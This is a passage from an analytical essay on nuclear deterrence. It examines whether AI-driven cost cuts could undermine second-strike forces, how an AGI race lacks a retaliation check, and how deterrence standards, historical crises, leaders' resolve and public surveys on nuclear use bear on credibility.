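- stop any missiles that survive
- overcome the political and moral resistance to using nuclear weapons

He argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all would cost too much, and that none of them is physically impossible. AI could remove this protection by doing most of the design, testing and management work that makes military hardware expensive.

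The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can defeat a missile defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more missiles would be a losing strategy. Pimpale thinks a country with such an advantage could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as the satellites and drones needed to find hidden weapons.

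Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The example requires a $100,000 interceptor, so the cost would have to fall by a factor of a hundred.

Even a factor of ten would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending goes on office work and engineering:

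| Type of spending | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% |
| Sales, legal work and administration | 21–22% |
| Producing the goods and services sold | 31–51% |

If AI made everything in the first two rows free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two to a little over three. AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent to reduce the total tenfold.

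Pimpale has a reasonable answer to part of this. Production includes a lot of engineering work, and the price of a component includes the supplier's research and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings on engineering work could spread through the whole supply chain, but they would be largest for specialised parts made in small numbers and smaller for fuel, metal and physical tests.

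Another disadvantage of interceptors in orbit is that most are over the wrong part of the earth at any given moment. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be sure of stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a missile that climbed faster. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. The same interceptors could protect against a missile launched from somewhere else at another time, but several missiles fired together from one place could overwhelm them.

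In the longer essay, Pimpale suggests a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors. At 1,600 per missile, that would stop about 60 missiles like the Hwasong-18 fired from the same area. The constellation would be far too small to stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop what a small nuclear state had left after a first strike.

### Building time and the need for everything to work

The longer essay estimates that a country would need two to five years to build these systems once its AI lead was large enough. It puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have similar AI long before the United States finished building the systems. Pimpale thinks the lead may grow, because a country with better AI can use it to speed up its AI research. He accepts that physical experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, however capable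 the AI was.

A rival could see many of the preparations. Launching tens of thousands of interceptors would be hard to hide, although Pimpale suggests disguising a smaller system as something else, such as a data centre in space. Winter-Levy is more worried about software that gets more out of intelligence the attacker already collects, since such an improvement could be rapid and invisible.

Generous and colleagues worry that defenders would respond too slowly. The first Columbia-class missile submarine will take about 11 years to build, and even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Some useful measures are much faster, such as making decoys, digging tunnels or keeping more submarines at sea. Pimpale himself expects a larger arsenal and a higher level of alert to work in the short term, before the attacker's lower costs give it an advantage.

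The attack is much harder because everything must work at once. If the attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each of the first four requirements on Pimpale's list, it would have only a 66 percent chance of meeting all four. A missile defence with a 50 percent chance of stopping whatever was left would raise the overall chance of avoiding retaliation to about 83 percent, which still leaves about a one-in-six chance of losing at least one city.

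This calculation assumes that the requirements are independent, which may be wrong. One improvement in AI could help meet several of them at once, making complete success more likely than calculated. Several parts of the plan could also fail together, for example if they all used software with the same flaw.

### Whether a leader could be certain enough

Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe that the locations were correct despite any attempts at deception, and then order an attack that nobody had been able to rehearse, using hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons.

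*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects AI to transform military technology but reaches a similar conclusion. It considers a disarming strike possible for a country with a large technological lead, but doubts that the country could ever be certain enough of success to risk one.

An attacker could test some of its sensors in peacetime by counting the submarines missing from port and checking each day whether it had found them all. To be 95 percent confident that it failed on fewer than 1 percent of days, it would need about 300 successful checks in a row. Even this would be weak evidence about a war, in which the submarines might use decoys and tactics that their navy had kept secret.

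The objection that an attacker could not be certain of success is strongest in peacetime, when a leader can avoid all risk of nuclear retaliation by not attacking. In a severe crisis, a leader might expect the other side to attack anyway. Loss argues that a "good enough" first strike could then look attractive as a way to limit the damage. AI could therefore make war more likely even if a disarming strike never becomes certain to succeed. Rivals who fear such a strike might also adopt launch on warning, despite the danger of false alarms.

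### State B against a better-equipped attacker

Suppose that AI raises the attacker's chance of destroying a dispersed mobile missile from 0.7 to 0.9, and its chance of destroying a submarine at sea from 0.2 to 0.6. The submarine figure is much more pessimistic than Stefanick or Sanchez would support for a quiet submarine in the open ocean. State B is on alert, and everything else stays the same:

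| | Earlier estimate | With AI-assisted detection |
|---|---|---|
| Silo warheads surviving | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Mobile warheads surviving | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Submarine warheads surviving | 38.4 | 19.2 |
| **Total surviving** | **55.5** | **26.3** |
| **Average arriving** | **20** | **9** |
| Chance of losing all three submarines, if their fates are independent | 0.8% | 22% |
| Chance of losing all three, if one breakthrough decides their fate | 20% | 60% |

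The average number of warheads that arrive falls by about half, but the chance of losing every submarine rises much more. If the submarines' survival depends on a single breakthrough, the average of 26 surviving warheads is also misleading, because there is a 60 percent chance that only about seven survive and a 40 percent chance that about 55 do.

The mobile missiles may also share a weakness. If they either all survive or are all lost, and the same is true of the submarines, State B now has about a 1-in-16 chance of losing every warhead, up from about 1 in 60 with the earlier detection figures.

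Some cheap countermeasures would undo much of this. Suppose State B builds one convincing decoy for each of its 50 dispersed launchers, and the attacker has only 50 warheads to use against the launchers and decoys combined. The attacker would have to choose targets at random, so about 27 launchers would survive instead of five. The total number of surviving warheads would rise from 26 to about 49, and an average of 17 would arrive. If the attacker had another 50 warheads, however, the decoys would make no difference.

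### Why an AI race may lack a second strike

Countries are also competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the intellectual work people can. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), Tan argues that this race has no equivalent of a second strike, so fear of disaster would not restrain it the way fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers.

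Tan compares how large a prize would have to be to make each gamble worthwhile. In the nuclear case, V is the value of disarming the enemy, I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the first strike succeeds. A state that waits is assumed to survive and lose nothing. It should therefore attack only if the prize is larger than:

**V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

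Suppose an attacker would lose 10 by striking and 1,000 more if the other side retaliated. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than 122. If the loss from retaliation would be 2,000, the threshold rises to 233. Surviving weapons affect both π and D, because they make complete success less likely and failure more damaging.

In the AGI race, π is the chance that the new AI is safe, and D is the damage if it causes a global catastrophe. The country that deploys first pays the development cost I and receives most of the prize if the AI is safe. The other country receives a share, S. If the AI is unsafe, both countries suffer the same damage. The expected damage, (1 − π) × D, therefore appears in both countries' results and cancels out when a country compares going first with coming second:

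**V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)**

With the same numbers and nothing for the loser, the threshold is only 11, no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. If the prize is worth 50, the expected loss is 65 for the country that goes first and 100 for the country that goes second. Each would rather go first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed the AI. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

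The cancellation depends on the assumption that a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally and would be equally likely whichever went first. If coming second spared a country half the damage, the threshold in this example would rise from 11 to 67. The model also assumes the rival will deploy its AI if the first country waits. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race begins. In that model, both sides can hold back if the expected harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of going first.

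The threshold is so low because Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, since the winner would dominate it militarily and economically. That outcome would be much less likely if the loser still had a nuclear force that could survive an attack. Goldstein and Salib argue that such a country might lose its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory. If the loser kept 40 percent of the prize, the threshold in the example would rise from 11 to 56, although the size of the catastrophe would still not affect it.

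## How much surviving force is enough to deter

State B's enemy can expect about 7 warheads to arrive if it attacks in peacetime and about 20 if State B is on alert. Even if those figures were exact, they would not show whether the enemy is deterred. One government might refuse to risk a single city for any gain, while another might risk several if it believed State B was about to attack anyway.

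Strategists use the term "unacceptable damage" for the level of expected retaliation that an attacker would not risk. That level depends on the attacker's judgement, so the victim can only guess at it. Governments still have to decide how many weapons to build, and they have used very different standards.

### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, expressed unacceptable damage as a number. Under his standard of assured destruction, American forces had to be able to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy a set share of the Soviet Union. In the best-known version, they had to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the population and destroy half of the country's industry.

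The standard followed from a study of the alternative, which was to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent describes spending most of a year as an air force general comparing ways to do this, including missile defences and fallout shelters. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack that cost less. If the United States could not protect itself at an affordable price, it could at least guarantee retaliation. Pimpale expects AI to overturn this same cost argument.

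McNamara's criteria gave planners a point at which to stop buying weapons. But they rested on an untestable judgement about what Soviet leaders would find intolerable. They also set a standard that few countries can meet. *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010) expresses doubt that North Korea or Iran could build a force able to devastate American society after a first strike, even by 2050. If deterrence required assured destruction, small nuclear states could hardly deter the United States.

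### Minimum deterrence and first-strike uncertainty

Supporters of minimum deterrence think that far less is enough. *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016) describes a minimum deterrent as the very limited force needed to threaten an opponent's society in retaliation. Lyle Goldstein (2022) argues in *Raising the minimum* that ratios between arsenals are deceptive because a very small number of arriving weapons is enough to deter, and the rest would only hit rubble. He calculated that if China went from 350 warheads to 1,000, the American lead would shrink from about 11 to 1 to about 4 to 1, but he thinks this would change little.

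A minimum deterrent can be small, but its owner still expects it to work. Deterrence through first-strike uncertainty requires less, because the attacker only has to doubt that it would destroy all of the victim's nuclear weapons, and the victim may doubt its own ability to retaliate. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) defines first-strike uncertainty as the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation after a first strike.

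Wu contrasts it with assured retaliation, which has to work even after a surprise attack with no warning. He lists four ways to achieve that:

- own so many weapons that some are bound to survive
- keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea
- launch silo-based missiles on warning
- keep mobile missiles constantly moving

A state that does none of these can still hope that its enemy will not take the risk. Wu thinks some strategists rely on this hope too easily, because a very small chance of retaliation may not deter anyone. State B reaches different levels on the different standards:

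| Standard | What it requires | State B in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Assured destruction | Destroying a large, fixed share of the enemy's society | Fails against a large country, with about 7 warheads arriving on average |
| Minimum deterrence | Reliably destroying a few cities | Doubtful, because there is a 30% chance that no order gets through |
| First-strike uncertainty | A serious chance of some retaliation | About a 70% chance that at least one warhead arrives |

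### Forces that can limit damage

Some strategists reject all three standards as too low, mainly because of allies. The United States promises to defend countries in Europe and Asia, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. An enemy that could destroy American cities in return might not believe this promise. As Goldstein explains, the United States therefore keeps a large and accurate arsenal so that an enemy has to consider that America might strike its nuclear forces.

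Allies may also be harder to convince than enemies. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that it took 5 percent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. The National Institute for Public Policy's *A New Strategic Review for a New Age* (2025) argues that allies' needs must help determine the size and type of American forces. It notes that some allies objected when the United States retired a nuclear cruise missile, and that doubts about American protection have led some to discuss acquiring their own nuclear weapons.

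This is a good reason to think that protecting other countries is harder than deterring an attack on one's own. But a force that can limit damage by destroying the enemy's weapons also gives the enemy a reason to use those weapons early.

### The cost of going first and the cost of going second

The standards so far compare the consequences of attacking with those of doing nothing. Kent came to think this was the wrong comparison in a crisis, because a leader who expects to be attacked has to compare striking first with waiting and possibly striking second. He and David Thaler turned this idea into a method in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

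Kent's memoir, also published by RAND, gives the formulas. Each side's assets include its people, its war industry, its leaders and the forces it could send abroad. The cost of a nuclear war to one side is:

**Cost = share of its own assets destroyed + 0.3 × share of the enemy's assets left intact**

The factor of 0.3 reflects the assumption that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about damaging the other one. An analyst can choose a different value. The index of first-strike stability then combines both sides:

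**Index = (cost of going first ÷ cost of going second) for one side × the same ratio for the other**

An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first, and an index of 0 means that at least one side could strike first without losing anything.

Suppose an enemy first strike and any follow-up attacks would destroy 80 percent of State B's assets. Retaliation would destroy 20 percent of the enemy's assets if State B was at peacetime readiness and 40 percent if it was on alert. If State B struck first, the enemy would lose 60 percent and State B 70 percent. The cost to the enemy of striking State B in peacetime would therefore be 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.26.

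| | State B in peacetime | State B on alert |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's cost of going first | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Enemy's cost of going second | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| State B's cost of going first | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| State B's cost of going second | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| **Stability index** | **0.30** | **0.56** |

The ratios also show how likely each side must think an attack is before it does better by striking first. For the enemy, that threshold is 0.26 ÷ 0.69, or 38 percent, assuming it loses nothing by waiting unless State B attacks. The threshold rises to 67 percent when State B goes on alert.

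Kent drew the unpopular conclusion that putting forces on alert early in a crisis can make war less likely. This is true if the other side's expectations stay the same, but an alert may also look like preparation for an attack. If State B's alert raised the enemy's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 to 70 percent, the enemy would become more likely to strike. Kent recognised that stress, bad information and misread intentions could cause a war, but he did not think anyone could quantify them. He preferred forces that are safe every day without going on alert.

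The index is also limited because it measures the incentive to strike first and leaves out the incentive to start a war for gain. Kent found that stability could be high when only one side had very strong missile defences, because the defended side would suffer little and the other side would suffer badly whoever struck first. Stability of this kind would offer the undefended side little reassurance. Kent used the index to compare possible forces, not as an absolute measure of safety.

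### How totals mislead

Fewer weapons can make a first strike more tempting. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler found that cutting American and Soviet forces might reduce stability, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. For example, a treaty that cut the number of missile submarines without increasing the share at sea would remove some of the weapons most likely to survive.

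More weapons can also be harmless, or even helpful. If each side has plenty of weapons that the other cannot find, extra missiles in silos change little. Kent and his colleagues found, but chose not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on a treaty would improve stability, because an enemy cannot target missiles whose location it does not know.

Equal missile defences can let one country strike first without suffering missile retaliation while leaving the other exposed to it. In one of Kent's examples, the Soviet Union has 7,000 missile warheads, the United States has 5,000, and each side can shoot down 3,800. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the United States has 3,800 warheads left to fire back, and Soviet defences can stop them all. If the United States strikes first, Soviet defences stop every warhead aimed at Soviet silos, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in retaliation.

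Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences would generally weaken stability, although a small defence against accidental launches or minor powers might not.

Public debate in the Cold War compared launchers, warheads and throw-weight (the payload a missile force can lift). Salman, Sullivan and Van Evera objected in *Analysis or Propaganda?* (1989) that such totals do not show whether a force could carry out its missions.

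In a 2012 report to Congress, the US Defense Department found that even if Russia went well above New START's limits and attempted a disarming strike, its extra warheads would have "little to no effects" on America's assured ability to retaliate. The main reason was that several American missile submarines are always at sea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOD*, an analysis of the report's declassified parts.

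The finding is strong evidence that a lead in warheads does not by itself make a country more secure. But it covered Russian forces only up to 2022, before most of China's nuclear expansion, and it depended on the submarines staying hidden. It also concerned America's ability to retaliate, not whether extra Russian weapons could frighten American allies.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American forces could deliver thousands of warheads, and Soviet forces could deliver far fewer. President John F. Kennedy believed there were about two dozen missiles on the island.

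Preble and Ruiz (2026) use the records of Kennedy's meetings in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* to argue that the American advantage gave him little confidence. On 16 October 1962, while considering whether an attack could destroy the missiles in Cuba before they were launched, Kennedy said, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." After the crisis, he told McNamara that those missiles alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me".

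These remarks are unusually good evidence because they come from the person who had to decide. They suggest that even a small and exposed force can matter to a much stronger opponent. But Kennedy made the second remark afterwards, and he took serious risks during the crisis, including a naval blockade of Cuba. The missiles may have made him more cautious without determining what he did.

The end of the crisis also supports more than one reading. The Soviet Union removed its missiles, which looked like a victory for the stronger side, but Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He hid the deal even from his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, who later ran American foreign policy without knowing about it. Preble and Ruiz conclude that compromise rather than superiority resolved the crisis. That is partly right, but the missiles in Turkey were obsolete and Washington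 was already considering removing them, so Kennedy gave up less than it might appear.

### China's uncertain retaliation

China provides a longer test of whether doubt about the success of a first strike deters an attacker. In 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border, Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack. Wu finds that neither government believed China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China had a few bombers, which Soviet defences could probably shoot down, and a few missiles that were slow to prepare.

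The turning point for foreign governments came in the mid-1970s, when China had deployed about 25 DF-3 missiles. The missiles were mobile, but each needed a convoy of service trucks and at least four hours of preparation. Even so, American intelligence concluded in 1974 that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR".

Chinese leaders had less confidence in their missile force than foreigners did because they knew that its crews could not launch the missiles without outside technicians. The force held its first independent launch exercise in 1977. For years afterwards, it could not operate its missiles for about six months of every year because experienced soldiers left and recruits had to be trained. According to Wu, Chinese leaders did not become confident in their ability to retaliate until the mid-1980s, about ten years after foreigners had begun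 to believe in it.

He attributes the gap to what each side could see. Foreign analysts could find evidence that China had deployed missiles but could not tell whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could. Deterrence may therefore have rested on an attacker's overestimate. An analyst who correctly calculated how many Chinese missiles would arrive in 1975 would have underestimated what Moscow feared.

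Wu concludes that the threshold for deterrence is surprisingly low and requires only mobile missiles that can reach the enemy and some effort to hide them. But there is less evidence about Soviet beliefs than about American ones. Soviet intelligence estimates are not available, so Wu relies on a Russian specialist who wrote in 1994 that China had not built a substantial force until 1974.

China has not settled for that threshold. Its arsenal is now far larger, although Wu's later modelling showed that its retaliation was still far from assured in 2010. Goldstein believes that Chinese leaders came to see their old minimum as too small to stop Washington from using its nuclear advantage in a crisis over Taiwan, and wanted a force that would impress even the most hawkish American officials. If he is right, how much force is enough depends on which enemy leaders must be convinced and what the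 dispute is about.

### What the absence of an attack proves

An attack may not happen for many reasons, so the fact that nobody attacked China does not show that its small force worked. In 1969 China's size and population restrained the Soviet Union, which did not yet fear Chinese nuclear weapons. A Soviet marshal, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly explained the following year that a large nuclear attack would mean world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting.

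The United States is an even weaker test for the later period. According to Goldstein, American strategists in the 1970s and 1980s were considering how to help China deter the Soviet Union, and they offered China intelligence. Because the United States was helping China, the lack of an American attack is almost no evidence of how well Chinese missiles deterred Washington.

A long peace proves little about whether a nuclear force deters attack, partly because nobody knows how likely an attack would have been without it. If a country with no nuclear deterrent faced a 1 percent chance of attack each year, it would still have about a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 years without being attacked. If the yearly risk were 10 percent, that chance would be only about half a percent, and 50 years of peace would be strong evidence that something had prevented an attack. Even then, something other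 than the threat of retaliation could have prevented it.

*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) objects that much conventional wisdom about nuclear weapons cannot be disproved. Preble and Ruiz, who think a survivable retaliatory force is enough to deter, accept that confident claims about what nuclear weapons have deterred are speculative. Records of leaders who considered an attack and explained why they held back are better evidence than the number of peaceful years. Such records are rare, and the reasons recorded in 1962 differ from those recorded in 1969.

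### Whether superiority helps in a crisis

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues the opposite in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He thinks the nuclear balance affects how much each side expects to lose in a war. The side that expects to lose less can run greater risks, so its opponent is more likely to back down. He disputes that every nuclear war between major powers would be equally disastrous. Losing two cities would be terrible, but a leader who expected to lose two might act very differently from one who expected to lose fifty.

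Kroenig supports this with mathematical models and past crises, in which he finds that the state with nuclear superiority tends to prevail. His cases include the Cuban missile crisis, the 1969 Sino-Soviet clashes, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan.

His critics raise several objections, which Preble and Ruiz collect:

- **Warhead totals are a poor measure of superiority**, just as they are of retaliation.
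- **Extra damage may stop mattering.** Charles Glaser argues that after tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, the apparent differences between larger and smaller attacks are probably illusory. Standard models neglect much of the harm from fire, fallout and social collapse.
- **The theory may explain too much.** Todd Sechser argues that if both sides knew the balance and it decided the outcome, the weaker side would give in at once and there would be no crisis.
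- **Nuclear threats often fail.** Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 16 percent of their attempts to coerce opponents without them, while states with no nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 percent.

Sechser's point about known balances is weaker than it looks, because two governments can estimate the same balance differently and each act on its own estimate. The 16 percent figure is limited evidence about deterrence, because it comes from attempts to make an opponent change its behaviour, which is harder than deterring an attack. Nuclear states may also make more ambitious demands, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons helped.

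Kroenig's historical evidence has a similar problem. The state with more warheads often has a larger economy and army too, so it might have won without the extra warheads. In 1969 the Soviet Union had other advantages besides nuclear weapons, and Cuba is much closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. There have been few nuclear crises, so changing the winner of one or two could change the result.

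Glaser's objection is the most useful for estimating deterrence because it shows where superiority could matter. An attacker's extra weapons could change its decision if they reduced the expected retaliation from 7 warheads to zero, but probably not if they reduced it from 200 to 150. State B is close enough to the lower range to worry about its enemy's advantage, but the United States and Russia are not.

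A weaker state may also care more about what is at stake. Lauren Sukin studied crises between very unequal nuclear powers and found that a numerical advantage brought no benefit or even backfired, because the weaker side tends to show greater resolve when its survival is in danger.

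## Whether political resolve can be assessed

The estimate for State B leaves out the kind of resolve that Sukin found in weaker nuclear states. Its 0.7 chance that a launch order gets through accounts for the risk that leaders are killed or transmitters broken, but not for the risk that a surviving leader won't want to retaliate.

Political resolve, leaders' willingness to order retaliation and accept the consequences, depends on the situation as well as the person. A leader who would retaliate for the destruction of the capital might not retaliate for the loss of a remote missile base or an attack on an ally.

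### Three separate questions

An assessment of resolve has to keep three questions apart:

- **Would the leader order retaliation?** This determines what happens after an attack.
- **Does the attacker believe it?** This determines whether there is an attack at all.
- **Would the public support it?** This matters only if public opinion influences the leader or the attacker.

British politicians have given different answers about whether they would have used nuclear weapons. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said after leaving office that he would have done so if it had become necessary. Denis Healey, who at one time would have made the decision if the prime minister had died, later said that he would not have retaliated. Soviet planners had no way of knowing either man's answer at the time.

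### Why retaliate at all

Suppose an enemy destroys State B's silos, garrisons and ports but spares its cities. The enemy still has hundreds of warheads and threatens to use them on those cities if State B fires back. State B has two submarines left at sea. Firing their missiles would kill millions of people without undoing the attack, and the enemy would probably destroy State B's cities in response. A leader who cared only about saving lives at home would hold fire, and if the enemy expects this, the submarines do not deter the original attack.

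Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped deterrence theory in the 1960s, argued that a leader can gain by giving up the freedom to choose. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A government can do something similar by delegating launch authority or making a public promise that would be humiliating to break.

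Schelling's other well-known answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, the risk of an accident rises for both, and the other may give in. In the same way, a government that would never choose nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one. If its opponent values a disputed province at 10 and a nuclear war at minus 1,000, a 1 percent risk of war is as bad for the opponent as losing the province.

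He also pointed out that a war does not end with the first strike. If the attacker still has cities to lose and the victim still has weapons, the victim could fire a few and threaten to fire the rest, which might stop the attack or improve the terms of peace.

These answers make retaliation more believable but not certain. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, two scholars of nuclear brinkmanship, object that public threats and high alert levels still leave a person to decide whether to retaliate (cited in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). Schelling's answers also leave out the simpler possibility that a leader whose country has just suffered a nuclear attack may want revenge, so an attacker would be taking a great risk if it counted on that leader to calculate calmly.

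### Stakes, statements and costly signals

The simplest evidence of resolve is what a country stands to lose. Almost any government would see a nuclear attack on its own territory as a threat to its existence, but an attack on an ally is less clearly such a threat. President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Stakes are useful evidence because an attacker can judge them without knowing what a leader is thinking, but they show only that the leader would have a reason to fight.

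Official statements are weaker evidence because a bluffing leader would make them too. Robert McNamara wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. Declared American policy under both presidents was to use them first if NATO was losing a war in Europe.

Russia's threats over Ukraine are harder to interpret. On the day of the 2022 invasion, President Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". *National Will to Fight in Allied Democracies* (Wild and Fraser, 2026) describes how Russia lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons in 2024. Western countries sent Ukraine large quantities of arms, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. But NATO forces did not join the fighting,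 so the threats may have partly worked.

A signal is more informative if a bluffing leader would lose a lot by sending it. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of loss. A government sinks costs when it gives up resources immediately, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands by doing something that will leave it worse off if it later backs down, such as making a public promise.

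A signal that is risky to send can reveal much more about a leader's resolve than one that is easy to send. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that State B's leader is willing to retaliate. The leader then makes a fierce speech, which 95 percent of willing leaders and 90 percent of unwilling ones would also make. The attacker should raise its estimate only to 51 percent. If the leader instead gives submarine commanders authority to fire, which 60 percent of willing leaders but only 10 percent of unwilling ones would do, the estimate should rise to 86 percent. In practice, nobody knows these percentages, and the attacker may never learn that the leader delegated this authority.

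Only explicit public promises seem to constrain leaders. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found in an experiment that Americans punished a president for failing to carry out an explicit nuclear threat but not a vague one. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found that countries with a formal defence pact with a nuclear state were less likely to become targets of violent disputes. This fits the idea that treaties signal resolve, but nuclear states may also choose allies that were already safer.

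### Past behaviour and leaders' records

Governments often say that they must stand firm in one dispute to be believed in the next. Daryl Press challenged this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He used records of German decisions before the Second World War, and of American and British decisions over Berlin and Cuba, to study how leaders judged their opponents' threats.

The Berlin crises were a good test of whether a record of bluffing destroys credibility. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines for a settlement over West Berlin in 1958 and 1961, and let both pass. If bluffing had destroyed his credibility, Western leaders should have taken him less seriously the second time. Press found that they took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet power grew. He concluded that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether the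 opponent kept its word before.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo defended the importance of reputation in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). In a statistical analysis, they found that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that studying crises hides much of reputation's effect, because an opponent that expects a country to stand firm may never start a crisis with it.

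Both findings can be right. Power and interests may dominate the discussion once a crisis has begun, while reputation influences which crises happen. Countries that back down may also have weaknesses that the data do not capture, which would make reputation look more important than it is. Neither approach has a direct precedent for nuclear retaliation, so an analyst can only extrapolate from how a country behaved when much less was at stake.

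An individual leader's record has the same limitation. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam found in 2014 that leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start military disputes. Their finding is a modest average difference across many leaders, and starting a border clash is very different from answering a nuclear attack. AI systems that profile leaders would have the same shortage of relevant cases. A change of government can also suddenly make a profile useless.

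### Surveys on nuclear use

Most surveys about nuclear weapons concern first use, so they bear on retaliation only indirectly. Sagan and Valentino (2017) report the best-known experiment in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima (Stanford News, 2017). In the story, Iran had started a war that had killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade and lose about 20,000 more American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

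Different groups of respondents read about different bombings:

| Attack on an Iranian city | Share preferring it to an invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 deaths | 67% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 deaths | 56% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million deaths | Almost half |

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that around 59 percent of respondents said they would support the president's decision if he ordered a nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. In the 2-million case, some people who did not prefer the strike would therefore still have backed it afterwards. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons in a war.

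*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extends the experiment to 2,957 Americans surveyed in autumn 2024 and varies the number of soldiers at risk. About 14 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians when the story did not mention American deaths, compared with 50 percent when it predicted 40,000 American deaths. For a strike killing 2 million, support rose from 15 to 36 percent. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to save only 100 soldiers.

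The options offered also affected support for nuclear use. Among respondents who could initially choose only between a ground war and a nuclear strike killing 2 million people, 28 percent chose the strike. When the researchers added a nuclear strike killing 100,000, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent. Some respondents said the smaller strike seemed acceptable compared with the larger one. If leaders react the same way, the advisers who draw up a president's list of options could affect whether the president retaliates.

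Support for nuclear use was much lower in a survey that asked about retaliation. In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison, Herzog and Ko showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. Few in any of the three countries wanted nuclear retaliation. The Iran results are therefore not a general measure of Americans' willingness to use nuclear weapons. People appear to respond strongly to the details of the case, including whether their own soldiers are in danger.

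Public opinion can affect what officials expect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees. Participants considered a response to an Iranian chemical attack, retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, and a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan. Telling them that the public supported a nuclear strike changed their beliefs about whether leaders would order one and made other countries' nuclear threats more credible to them.

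Surveys of the public are a reasonable guide to how officials will react to new information, but a poor guide to how many officials would use nuclear weapons. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental results from the public and officials and found that the effects went in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. But other researchers have found that the two groups differ greatly in their basic support for nuclear use.

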